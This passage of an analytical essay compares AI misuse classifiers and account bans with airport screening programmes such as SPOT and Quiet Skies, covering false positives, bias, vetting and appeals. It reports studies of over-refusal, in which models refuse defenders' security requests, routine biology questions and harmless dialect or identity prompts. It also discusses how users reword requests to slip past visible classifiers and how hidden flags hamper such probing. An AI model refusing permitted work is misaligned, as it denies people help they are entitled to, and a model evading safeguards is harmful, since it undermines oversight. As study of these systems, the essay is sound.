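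Companies can take milder steps than calling the police. In autumn 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls under which it may notify the parents of a linked teenage account when it sees signs of acute distress. In April 2026, it announced a similar feature for adults who name a trusted contact. A mistaken message to a parent usually does less harm than a mistaken police visit, so under the cost formula it is justified at a lower probability of danger, though messaging a parent does not help if the family is the target.

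### Why reviewers miss rare cases

Human reviewers can discard a classifier's false flags before anyone acts on them, but they also discard some true ones, and a larger share of them when true flags are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects that roughly imitated luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They had learned to expect no tool and stopped searching too soon.

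Fleck and Mitroff (2007, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*) objected that many of these misses happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Such mistakes can't be the whole explanation, though, because experienced radiologists show the effect in their ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) added mammograms to a clinic's normal workload, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

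Reading a conversation is different from searching a picture, so these rates may not carry over to OpenAI's reviewers. If they did, reviewers would miss 30% of the dangerous accounts a classifier flagged when only 1% of its flags were right, and 7% when half were right. For a classifier that flags 95% of dangerous accounts, the combined detection rate would be about 67% in the first case and 88% in the second. False positives can therefore lower detection even when reviewers see every dangerous account the classifier flags.

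Workload probably makes this worse. OpenAI's small review team has millions of ChatGPT messages to review and is falling behind, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. A late report is also a failure. If the Florida man made his threat in March, as 박 reports, his deadline had passed before the local sheriff's office received the messages in May.

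Reviewers can also err by trusting the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

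Reviewers of flagged accounts know what the software concluded, and they can be biased toward either dismissing or accepting its conclusion. A reviewer might clear a quiet, ambiguous account because most flags are false, then accept the label on a novelist's account because the software gave it high confidence. These biases have opposite effects, but they don't necessarily cancel out. A company could reduce both by mixing known dangerous accounts and unflagged ones into the queue without telling reviewers which are which.

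In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers noticed the account, and some were worried enough to want the police involved, so neither bias explains what happened. More careful reading would not have changed the outcome unless the company had also changed its rule or the people who applied it.

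## Who bears the false positives

A false positive rate is an average over all harmless cases, so a rate of 0.05% can be accurate for a service as a whole while a small group of its users is wrongly flagged every week.

How much false positives harm a group depends on three things that can vary separately: how often the system wrongly flags its members per request or per trip, how often they are screened, and how much each flag harms them. A virologist who asks about viruses all day is screened more often than a curious lawyer, and a weaker answer can stop the virologist's work but hardly matters to the lawyer. Similarly, a SPOT referral that annoys one passenger could lead to an immigration arrest for another. A company could therefore prove that its classifier treats two groups' requests identically even though one group bears nearly all the harm.

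### How a small rate adds up

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests on a sensitive subject. Someone who sends 50 such requests in a day has a 2.5% chance of at least one false flag that day (1 − 0.9995^50). Over 250 working days, the chance rises to 99.8%, with about six false flags expected. Someone who sends one such request a week has a 2.6% chance of a false flag over a whole year, about the same as the heavy user's chance in a single day.

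The calculation treats flags as independent, which they probably aren't. A classifier that flags the name of the pathogen a researcher studies will keep flagging it, so some heavy users may get dozens of flags while others get none. The rate for sensitive requests is also probably higher than 0.05%, because Anthropic measured it across all traffic. If the classifier flagged one biology question in 20, as in the earlier example, a researcher who asked 50 a day would get two or three flags a day.

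Six fallbacks a year are a minor nuisance, but six account reviews are more serious. If reviewers wrongly ban the researcher after one false flag in 100, the researcher has a 6% chance of losing the account each year and 27% over five years.

SPOT's risk to frequent flyers was much smaller. It referred one in every 14,000 passengers, so somebody who went through checkpoints 100 times a year had about a 0.7% chance of being referred that year. Watch lists can be worse for the few people they affect, since a passenger who shares a suspect's name and date of birth may match on every flight.

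### Why the error rates can't all be equal

Even a carefully built classifier can't perform equally across groups on every measure. By Bayes' rule, precision depends only on the base rate and the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate. If two groups have the same detection rate and the same false positive rate, their precision can be equal only if their base rates are equal. The one useful exception is a classifier that never flags a harmless case, because all its flags are right in both groups. Researchers proved several versions of this theorem in 2016, during a dispute over whether a risk score used in US courts was biased against Black defendants.

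For example, suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous in group A and one in 100,000 in group B. A classifier that catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones in both groups has a precision of 16% in group A and 1.9% in group B, so a flagged request from group B is more likely to be harmless. To bring group B's precision up to 16% at the same detection rate, the company would have to cut that group's false positive rate to 0.005%. Harmless requests from group A would then be flagged ten times as often as those from group B.

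A critic can nearly always find some inequality between groups, but that does not prove that the system is biased. For rare threats, equal false positive rates seem a better goal than equal precision. Almost everyone in every group is harmless, and it is hard to justify making a harmless person ten times as likely to be flagged because a few more of their colleagues are dangerous. Equal precision can also be meaningless. TSA had no record of SPOT catching a terrorist, so its measured precision against terrorism was zero for every group.

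The theorem still allows a classifier to have the same detection and false positive rates in every group, as long as people accept that precision will differ, so it is not a reason for accepting unequal false positive rates.

Efficiency is a stronger reason for treating groups differently. Discover describes a case from Press's model of airport searches in which members of a profiled group are 100 times as likely as other travellers to be terrorists. Under the square-root rule, officers should search each member of that group ten times as often, including the innocent ones. The most efficient rule therefore gives the two groups very different false positive rates, even when the risk estimates are accurate.

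### What happens when the comparison passengers look alike

Behaviour screening was supposed to avoid this problem. According to GAO, officers following SPOT's procedures were to apply the signs without regard to race, colour, religion, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation or disability.

The most direct evidence on whether officers can do this comes from the small 2010 study of a foreign airport programme mentioned earlier. The officers' apparent success disappeared once the comparison passengers had similar physical attributes.

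The outcome in this study was another official's decision to ask more questions, so the same prejudice could have influenced both that decision and the behaviour officers' choice of passengers. Suppose airport security questions 10% of passengers from one ethnic group and 2% of everyone else, regardless of how they behave. If that group makes up 80% of the passengers picked by behaviour officers but only 20% of randomly selected passengers, security will question 8.4% of the officers' picks and 3.6% of the random passengers. The officers will look more than twice as good as chance, although behaviour played no part. Security would also question 8.4% of a comparison set with the same ethnic mix as the officers' picks.

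The study was small, so it could have missed a modest real effect, and it did not test SPOT. But it shows that a comparison with random passengers isn't enough. DHS could not have repeated the check from SPOT's own records, because the referral database had no field for a passenger's race or sex.

False positive rates can differ between groups even if officers aren't prejudiced. A 2010 review that GAO consulted found that behaviour natural to one ethnic group can look suspicious to an observer from another, and that shy or socially anxious people can look as if they are lying. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposes behaviour detection. Its report *Bad Trip* (2017) points out that a leaked list of SPOT signs included appearing not to understand questions, which would catch people who speak little English, and a trembling voice, which can have a medical cause.

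Another sign was a face pale from recently shaving off a beard. The ACLU traces this sign to police training material that explicitly linked it to Muslim men, and suggests that later lists dropped the reference to religion. Until late 2012, the TSA's training for behaviour officers used only Arab or Muslim terrorists as examples.

### Complaints of profiling

The best-documented case is at Newark airport. In January 2010, two managers from Boston finished an inquiry for TSA into claims that Newark's behaviour officers had referral quotas and were profiling passengers to meet them. GAO reports that they found no quotas, but that most officers believed more referrals led to promotion. They also concluded that a manager had directed profiling "on a limited basis". According to records obtained by the ACLU, the manager told officers to refer Dominicans, Mexicans and Puerto Ricans and to invent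 behaviours to justify the referrals. TSA officials told GAO that the manager was fired, but the ACLU, citing a judge's order that rejected the manager's appeal, says the penalty was a demotion.

Profiling of this kind could have made SPOT look more effective. In the programme's early years, 39% of the arrests that followed referrals were of people in the country illegally. Officers who picked out Latin American passengers could raise the arrest count without getting better at finding terrorists. The 2011 trial also counted arrests as successes, and suspected illegal entry was one of the reasons for arrest.

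In 2012, officers in Boston complained that colleagues were choosing passengers by their ethnic or racial appearance. DHS told GAO that its inspector general could not substantiate this. GAO replied that the inspector general had found no racial profiling to meet quotas, but had found evidence of "appearance profiling".

GAO also asked 25 randomly selected officers at four airports whether they had seen profiling. Five said it was happening at their airport, including at least one at each airport. Seven more officers contacted GAO on their own to report it. GAO did not verify these accounts. The seven volunteered reports can't be used to estimate how common profiling was, because officers with a complaint were more likely to contact GAO. The random sample is better evidence, but 25 officers are too few to estimate a national rate.

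A lack of data hampered TSA's investigations elsewhere. In 2013, an anonymous officer claimed that colleagues at Chicago O'Hare were encouraged to profile people of Middle Eastern descent, partly by watching passengers on Royal Jordanian and Etihad flights. TSA found no evidence of profiling, but according to the ACLU it relied mainly on data about nine passengers whom officers had referred to the police. If people of Middle Eastern descent made up 5% of O'Hare's passengers and officers were twice as likely to refer them, they would make up about 10% of referrals. The chance of finding none among nine would then be 39%, compared with 63% if officers treated everybody alike, so nine cases are too few to distinguish profiling of this kind from equal treatment.

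An inquiry in Honolulu had the same weakness. Two officers said that colleagues nicknamed the "Mexicutioners" were targeting Latino passengers. TSA could check the ethnicity of people referred to the police, but not of the larger number whom officers had only searched.

### TSA's response

In August 2012, the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered new training against discrimination. TSA also had to tell supervisors not to base appraisals on the number of referrals or arrests. These changes addressed the incentive to make more referrals and arrests, but TSA still could not tell whether they had worked. In March 2013, officials said they were studying whether they could record the race and national origin of referred passengers, and planned a pilot at about five airports. Four years later, the ACLU found that TSA still did not collect this information.

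GAO reported in 2019 that none of the seven checklists managers used to supervise behaviour detection included a check for profiling. TSA changed the checklists that October. GAO also counted about 3,700 civil rights complaints between October 2015 and February 2018. TSA's Multicultural Branch reviewed 2,059 and found indications of potential discrimination and unprofessional conduct in 1,066. The complaints covered all checkpoint screening, so they don't show how much of the problem came from behaviour detection.

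Machines can also have unequal false positive rates. In 2022, GAO reported that officials at all four airports it visited thought body scanners or other screening practices could lead to more searches of some passengers, such as transgender people, people with disabilities and those who wear religious headwear. TSA had no figures on this. It has since installed new scanner software at about 340 airports, and reported half as many pat-downs at the 20 or so it checked. This is an improvement, but the total number of pat-downs doesn't show whether women in headscarves, for example, are still more likely to be searched than other passengers.

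TSA also timed additional screening and found that passengers with disabilities in its sample got through it faster than others. The timings are evidence of how long a flag delays these passengers, but not of how often they are flagged. In its latest update, GAO still lists as open its recommendation that TSA assess whether its screening complies with its own rules against discrimination.

### Measured differences in AI refusals

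AI researchers can measure false positives more easily, because they can write several versions of a harmless prompt and see which ones a system blocks. Most studies that do this test model refusals or image-generator filters rather than the misuse classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI run. They are still the best evidence on which groups these classifiers are likely to treat worse.

Profession can affect who bears the false positives. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) uses 2,390 real requests from a US college cyber defence competition. All of them came from defenders, so every refusal was a false positive. Models refused requests containing security keywords 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of requests about malware analysis.

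Defenders became more likely to be refused when they said they were authorised to do the work. A model can reasonably ignore this claim, since attackers can make it too. But counting it against the user makes sense only if attackers make it more often than defenders do.

How often biologists are refused depends heavily on which model they use. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 leading models the same biology research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. They also scored each model by subtracting its false positive rate from its detection rate. Grok 4.20 scored highest, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests, so its users faced additional refusals without an obvious gain in safety.

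*BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that most answered the large majority of harmless biology questions. Frequent false positives in biology are therefore limited to particular products. Other developers have avoided them, though in some cases by also answering dangerous questions.

Before Anthropic revised its biology classifier in August, Fable 5 refused ordinary exam questions on anatomy, physiology and pharmacology, as well as routine descriptions of inherited metabolic diseases, according to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). The researchers could not tell whether the classifier or something else caused the refusals.

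*Dialect and identity.* *Not Safe for All* (2026) compared safety systems for image generators across five English dialects. One text filter blocked harmless prompts 28 percentage points more often in Chicano English than in Standard American English. Another, PromptGuard, blocked 44% of harmless prompts in African American English, 23 points more than in Standard American English. The researchers added a similar amount of misspelling to standard prompts and concluded that unusual text alone didn't explain the gap. The gap was close to zero for Indian English, and one of the other safeguards treated harmless prompts in African American English almost the same as standard ones. The bias depends on the safeguard's design, so a developer can reduce it.

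The labels on the training data may be part of the cause. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study in which classifiers trained on human judgments were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. People who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. Anthropic's classifiers learn largely from examples written by a language model. This may avoid the annotators' mistakes, but it could leave the classifiers with very little dialect to learn from.

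Writing in a dialect doesn't always lead to more refusals. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared over 24,000 answers from two open models and found that the models refused users who wrote in a dialect less often than users who stated their identity. The dialect users' answers were also less filtered and could be more hostile. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a small model refused to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" in case its answer seemed discriminatory. Unlike the image filters, which react to the form of the English, these models seem to react to the mention of an identity.

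The evidence on language points more to missed threats and useless answers than to extra false positives. *TukaBench* (2026) tested harmless prompts in English and six African languages. Models often refused close to half of them, but the clearer difference between languages was that the African-language prompts got more irrelevant answers. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmful requests in languages with little training data, while still answering harmless ones. A company that noticed this might lower its threshold for those languages, which would catch more attackers but also wrongly flag more of the other people who speak them.

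None of these studies measures false flags on real traffic by group. Only the companies have that traffic, and they usually don't know a user's race or profession. TSA didn't record such information either. But the companies could run their classifiers on the same harmless prompts written in different dialects, without collecting any personal data.

### What complaints add

Complaints are better evidence that false positives happen than of how often they happen. The security professionals who objected to Fable 5's safeguards at its launch described real interruptions, but people whose work went smoothly had no reason to contact a journalist. Biologists' objections are easier to confirm, because Anthropic itself said in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

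People also have to notice a flag to complain about it. Anthropic at first hid its limits on AI research, so a safety researcher who got a worse answer in June might have blamed the model. A group may therefore complain little because it is rarely flagged by mistake or because it doesn't know when it is.

### Vetting people in advance

A better classifier can learn that a question about lab results is harmless, but it can't learn this about a request to write an exploit, because a penetration tester and a criminal may type the same words. The obvious remedy is to find out who the user is, which airports have tried with travelers on a large scale.

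TSA PreCheck began in October 2011. Its members volunteer personal information so that TSA can confirm they are low-risk, and then usually keep their shoes on and leave their laptops in their bags. GAO describes two other ways passengers could get quicker screening. One was an automated risk assessment of all passengers, which let people qualify for a particular flight without applying. In the other, Managed Inclusion, TSA chose people at the airport whom it had not vetted beforehand. The number of passengers getting quicker screening rose by about 300% in October 2013, when TSA expanded these methods.

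Under Managed Inclusion, TSA picked passengers at random, had behaviour officers watch them, and used dogs or trace detectors to check for explosives. TSA tested each layer separately and judged each one effective. But GAO found that by December 2014 TSA had not tested the system as a whole. TSA had planned to start doing so that October but couldn't say where or how.

Testing each screening layer separately can't show what happens when every layer misses the same person. Dogs and trace detectors both look for explosives, so only the behaviour officers could catch a passenger carrying a gun before the metal detector. A year earlier, GAO had found no good evidence that the officers' method worked. Even at the highest success ratio DHS reported, their programme, SPOT, would have caught less than 1% of attackers at its normal referral rate.

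Vetting spares the people it clears from false flags, but it improves the classifier's precision only slightly. Suppose it clears half of a service's users, none of them dangerous, and they are no longer screened. The base rate among the remaining users doubles, from one in a million to one in 500,000, and the precision of the classifier in the earlier example rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, so nearly every flag is still false. If reviewers keep reading the same number of flagged exchanges, all of those exchanges now come from the half who weren't cleared.

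Vetting users can remove a large share of the false positives if they are concentrated in one profession. If biologists receive 60% of a biology classifier's false flags and a company vets two thirds of those biologists, false flags fall by 40% without any change to the classifier. This is the best argument for programmes such as Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life-science professionals looser biology safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

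A mistaken approval may matter more for AI than for airports. A PreCheck member still walks through a metal detector, which can find a gun even if TSA was wrong to approve its owner. An approved biologist still faces some safeguards, but they are looser and allow work that the company otherwise considers too risky. If somebody steals an approved scientist's login, the checks on identity, employer and later use could also all fail together. As with Managed Inclusion, the company would have to test the whole process by having someone try to gain access under false pretences and then misuse it.

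### Who can qualify

Access programmes favour people who can prove what they do. Anthropic says its programme is for life-science professionals, and organisations apply for Mythos. A hospital or drug company can easily show that it has a reason to ask about toxins, but an independent researcher, a novelist, or a parent reading about a child's rare disease would find that harder. The students in the cyber defence competition were doing legitimate work, but many may have had no employer to vouch for them. Scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude can't become customers.

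Passengers didn't need to apply for TSA's automated assessment, and a similar approach could include some of these people. An AI company could loosen its safeguards for accounts with a long, harmless history. That would help an independent researcher who had used the service for years, but not a new user or someone who had chosen not to let the company keep their conversations. It would also give a patient attacker a reason to build up a good record first.

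Vetting doesn't fix bias in the classifier itself. Someone who writes in African American English has no credential that would stop the classifier from wrongly flagging their writing, and shouldn't need one. The developer has to measure how much more often the classifier wrongly flags these users, and retrain it.

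## Secret criteria, notice and appeal

TSA and the AI companies keep their exact screening rules secret because published rules are easier to avoid. As a result, people flagged by mistake don't know what to dispute, and outsiders can't check whether the rules work. Some screeners also hide the flags, which makes them harder for attackers to exploit but means that flagged people never find out and so can't appeal.

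### What an attacker gains from knowing the rules

Knowing a rule helps an attacker only if they can change what the rule measures. The leaked list of SPOT signs included a face pale from recently shaving off a beard, so a man who had read it could shave a week earlier. Knowing that a trembling voice also counted would help him much less, because he might not be able to stop the trembling. Similarly, someone who knows that a classifier reacts to the name of a toxin can leave the name out, but still has to include the chemistry to get a useful answer.

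Random selection works just as well when people know about it. If an airport announces that it searches one passenger in 50 at random, an attacker still has a one in 50 chance of being searched.

Secret criteria also become known over time. About 3,000 officers had to learn the SPOT signs, and the list reached the press in 2015. Even without a leak, attackers can learn a good deal by watching whom a system flags. The student paper that Taipale discussed describes how a terrorist group could defeat passenger profiling without knowing why it flags some people and not others. The group would send its members on harmless flights, note which of them officers single out, and give the attack to someone they leave alone.

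Testing what triggers a flag takes weeks and many plane tickets at an airport, but an AI user can test many wordings in minutes. Secret rules therefore protect an AI company less than they protect TSA, unless the company also hides its flags.

### An expert panel without the evidence

In May 2010, GAO recommended that DHS ask independent experts to assess its study comparing SPOT with random selection. According to GAO, DHS convened a panel of 12 researchers. But the panel had to work without the list of signs, the data or the final report.

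TSA treated the signs and the detailed findings as sensitive. A warning on the cover of the Department of Homeland Security's validation report restricts it to people with a "need to know". The people checking the study arguably had as strong a need as anyone. Some 3,000 officers already had the signs, so showing them to 12 researchers would have increased the number of people who could leak them by about 0.4%.

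Under these restrictions, the panel could judge whether comparing SPOT with random selection was a sensible design, but it couldn't have discovered the 20 signs that pointed the wrong way, which GAO found through its own analysis of the data.

Congress also heard about the study's result before it could learn of the panel's doubts. A DHS official testified about the study in April 2011, but DHS did not report the panel's opinions until June, and TSA gave GAO the panel's final report in August.

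GAO's audit was a better compromise. Its staff saw the signs and the data and wrote a restricted report for Congress. They then published a version that left out the signs, the study's detailed findings and some results on how referrals varied. Anyone could still read GAO's conclusion that the evidence did not support SPOT. The ACLU later published a copy of the restricted report, which the government had released under freedom of information law.

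### Quiet Skies

Quiet Skies was a TSA programme that kept both its rules and its flags secret. According to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2025), it used travel patterns and behavioural indicators to pick out travellers who were not on any government watch list. Air marshals then watched them on their flights. The Boston Globe made the programme public in 2018.

Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended Quiet Skies on 5 June 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reports that she said the program cost $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist.

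A record of preventing no attacks is weak evidence that Quiet Skies wasn't worth its cost. TSA's analysis of SPOT assumed that a major attack would cost $50 billion. On that assumption, Quiet Skies would have paid for itself by preventing one such attack every 250 years, and a programme that prevented attacks at that average rate would still have about a 94% chance of preventing none in any 15-year period. The better objection is that TSA had no evidence of a benefit. DHS's inspector general reported in 2020 that TSA lacked measures that could show whether Quiet Skies worked.

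TSA also kept a secret list of people exempt from the programme. The House Oversight Committee says the list included foreign dignitaries, athletes and some journalists. Such a list can be reasonable because, like PreCheck, it spares people known to be harmless. But travellers can apply for PreCheck, whereas hardly anyone could ask to be exempted from this programme, because TSA never told people it had flagged them. The list therefore favoured people with contacts in government.

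The committee's Republican chair alleges that spouses of Democratic officials got exemptions while opponents of the Biden administration faced more scrutiny. The best-known case involves Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman who supported Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. According to *Chairman Paul Brings to Light Biden’s Quiet Skies Weaponization* (Office of Senator Rand Paul, 2025), air marshals watched her on at least five domestic flights. Their records included her congressional portrait, and one marshal asked a colleague why she was a suspect.

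Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, denies that the programme was political. In *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025), he calls Gabbard's selection "automatic and well deserved" and says the process worked the same way under both parties, including in Trump's first term.

The published evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The air marshals who recognised Gabbard may have been following her because software had picked her, so their records don't show why TSA selected her. Automatic selection could still be unfair, because officials can write a rule with particular people in mind. An investigator would need the rule that flagged her, the date TSA adopted it and the number of other travellers it flagged. If Thompson is right, these facts would help to clear TSA, but the agency couldn't use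 them in its defence without revealing how the programme worked.

### Being mistaken for a suspect and being listed as one

Some innocent travellers have trouble at airports because they share a name with someone on a watch list. Others are on the list themselves because an official added them by mistake or on poor evidence.

The DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, which began in 2007, can usually fix a mistaken match. The traveller sends proof of identity, for which a passport is normally enough, and receives a redress number to enter when booking. Secure Flight uses the number to tell the traveller apart from the person on the list.

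A redress number does not help someone who is actually on the list. The programme can pass the complaint to the agencies responsible for the entry, but the traveller may not know what evidence would persuade them. In 2004, an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list by ticking the wrong boxes on a form. Police detained her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. The agent learned of his mistake only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath, and the following year a federal judge ordered the government to correct its records.

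At Paul's hearing on Quiet Skies in September 2025, air marshal Mark Crowder described how his wife ended up on a watch list. According to Paul's office, the FBI had mistakenly recorded, before she was listed, that she entered the Capitol on 6 January 2021, although neither her phone's location nor facial recognition placed her inside. Paul's office calls this mistaken identity, but proving her identity would not have helped because the watch list entry did refer to her.

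A traveller flagged by a rule may have no factual error to correct. If Quiet Skies flagged everyone who had flown a certain route, a harmless passenger's travel record would be accurate, and only the inference that they were dangerous would be wrong. Correcting that inference means changing the rule. A virologist flagged by a biology classifier for asking about a virus is in the same position, because they did ask about it.

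The law on notice comes mainly from cases about the no-fly list. For years, the government would neither confirm nor deny that anyone was on it. Thirteen Americans who couldn't fly challenged this, and in *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the procedure violated their right to due process. The government had to tell them whether they were on the list and give reasons specific enough for them to answer, though it could withhold details that would endanger national security. A few months later, the government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list.

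US citizens and permanent residents whom airlines turn away can now use the redress programme to learn whether they are on the no-fly list, and may get an unclassified summary of the reasons. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court found these revised procedures adequate for four of the original plaintiffs. It did not require the government to disclose all its reasons and evidence or hold a live hearing.

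The government has also tried to end lawsuits by taking the plaintiff off the list. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this did not end the case, even with a promise not to relist the man based on the information then available. The government had not shown that it wouldn't repeat the conduct he was challenging.

Courts have required much less when the consequences are milder. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), another appeals court held that the delays and extra searches faced by people on the wider watch list do not deprive them of a liberty the Constitution protects. Someone whose boarding passes are always marked SSSS, the code for extra screening, therefore has a weaker claim to an explanation than someone who can't board, even if both are innocent.

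### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, users could see when a question about biology or cybersecurity triggered a fallback. They could not see the safeguards on requests about developing frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Anthropic wrote in the original system card that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Ready, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Fable would answer such requests itself, but less well than it could. Anthropic's methods included altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations and retraining a small part of the model.

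Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but Anthropic argued that classifiers would also hold back the people most willing to break the terms.

The policy was disclosed but easy to miss. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it appeared in one paragraph of a 319-page document. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the launch announcement listed the other subjects covered by classifiers but omitted this one.

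Researchers and developers objected within hours. By the next day, Anthropic had said that it would make the safeguards visible and send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation to developers. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", the company said, and making them robust takes time. It said hidden safeguards could be narrower, so it could launch quickly with "very few false positives". Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff".

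A safeguard needs a wider margin when users can see its flags. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and the worrying ones score about 80. Rewording a request can lower its score by up to 20 points before the answer becomes useless. Users who can see the flags will keep rewording until a request gets through, so the company has to set the threshold near 60, which also flags harmless requests that score between 60 and 80. If users can't see the flags, most won't know to reword their requests, and a threshold just below 80 may be enough.

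Anthropic's launch safeguards for biology and cybersecurity fit this explanation, since their flags were visible and their margin was wide.

But a low number of false positives doesn't measure how much harm each hidden one does. Ready, who trains small search and recommendation models for a travel app, complained that when he got a bad answer, he couldn't tell whether the model was confused, his problem had no solution, or a hidden policy had taken effect.

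Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Suppose every affected answer is poor, and 5% of the model's other answers are also poor. For an average user, the chance that a poor answer came from the safeguards is then about 0.6%. For a developer with one request in 20 affected, it is 51%.

Hiding flags also makes it harder for a company to find its mistakes. The LessWrong essay argues that users' complaints had helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more precise, and that hidden flags would cut off this feedback. After the change, one reader commented that a request to fix the mathematics in a machine-learning paper had gone to Opus 4.8. The work was good enough that the reader wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.

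Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether hiding the flags would have fooled a serious competitor. If the safeguards cut the model's success rate on a type of task from 80% to 60%, someone comparing two wordings would need to run about 80 tasks with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A visible flag gives the same information on the first try. Hiding the flags would therefore force anyone probing the safeguards to run many more tasks, which a rival laboratory could probably afford but a developer like Ready could not.

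Another question in the essay is why Anthropic didn't hide its biology and cybersecurity flags, if hidden flags are harder to get around. One possible reason is that a deliberately weakened answer can do damage when the user thinks it's the model's best. A doctor who knows the answer came from a weaker model can check it elsewhere.

Willison welcomed Anthropic's decision to make the flags visible but would have preferred the company not to restrict this category of work at all.

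### Notice, reasons and appeals at AI companies

Anthropic's apps now tell a user which model answered when Fable's classifiers trigger a fallback. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal labeled with a category. A penetration tester can therefore see that the cybersecurity classifier was responsible and apply for looser limits.

Bans are harder to understand. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish general grounds for a ban, such as repeated violations of their usage policies, but a banned user can't tell from these which one applied. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, banned users can still log in to open an appeal form, and users who receive a warning can dispute it by email. OpenAI emails banned users a notice with an appeal link, and has a separate form for those who can't open the email.

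Some users say they never found out why OpenAI closed their accounts. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer in Kazakhstan writes that the company closed an account in March 2026 without naming a policy, rejected the appeal within a day and ruled out any further appeal. In another thread, *Account Deactivated*, OpenAI's support account confirmed a ban and said it could not give more information about the decision. Nobody has verified these users' claims, and some of the users may have broken the rules, but an innocent user who gets a reply like that has no specific accusation to rebut.

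In *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes a similar problem. Google had said it would reactivate the account within 72 hours of an appeal, but the account was still suspended after more than 90. The user had found an outside program connected to the account and disconnected it, apparently guessing that it had caused the suspension. The campaign site No AI Lockout reports that, for Google accounts in general, users can appeal only twice in some cases.

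Companies can act faster when they find the mistake themselves. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI restored a group of accounts that it had wrongly suspended, and it emailed their owners. The incident lasted less than three hours, according to *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), Pulsetic's copy of OpenAI's status record.

Anthropic also publishes the number of bans it reverses. The table's first row comes from Anthropic (2025), the second from a later Anthropic update, and the third from Anthropic (2026).

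| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The success rate of appeals more than tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes.

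The appeal figures also leave the total number of wrongful bans very uncertain. The 42,000 reversals equal about 0.4% of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the same half-year. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The true number is probably much lower, because people who run thousands of fake accounts have little reason to appeal each ban. But some wrongly banned users will have given up without appealing, and reviewers will have rejected other users' appeals by mistake. The figures also cover bans for every reason, so they are weak evidence about misuse classifiers in particular.

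In the United States, the constitutional right to due process binds the government, not private companies. A person banned from Claude or ChatGPT therefore can't rely on the no-fly rulings and depends mostly on the company's terms.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users more protection. A hosting service that suspends an account over content that breaks its rules must give clear and specific reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. Online platforms, except small ones, must also have a complaints procedure in which software doesn't decide alone. But according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act. A European user's right to reasons may therefore depend on which feature they were using, and it is unclear whether a fallback to a weaker model would count as a restriction.

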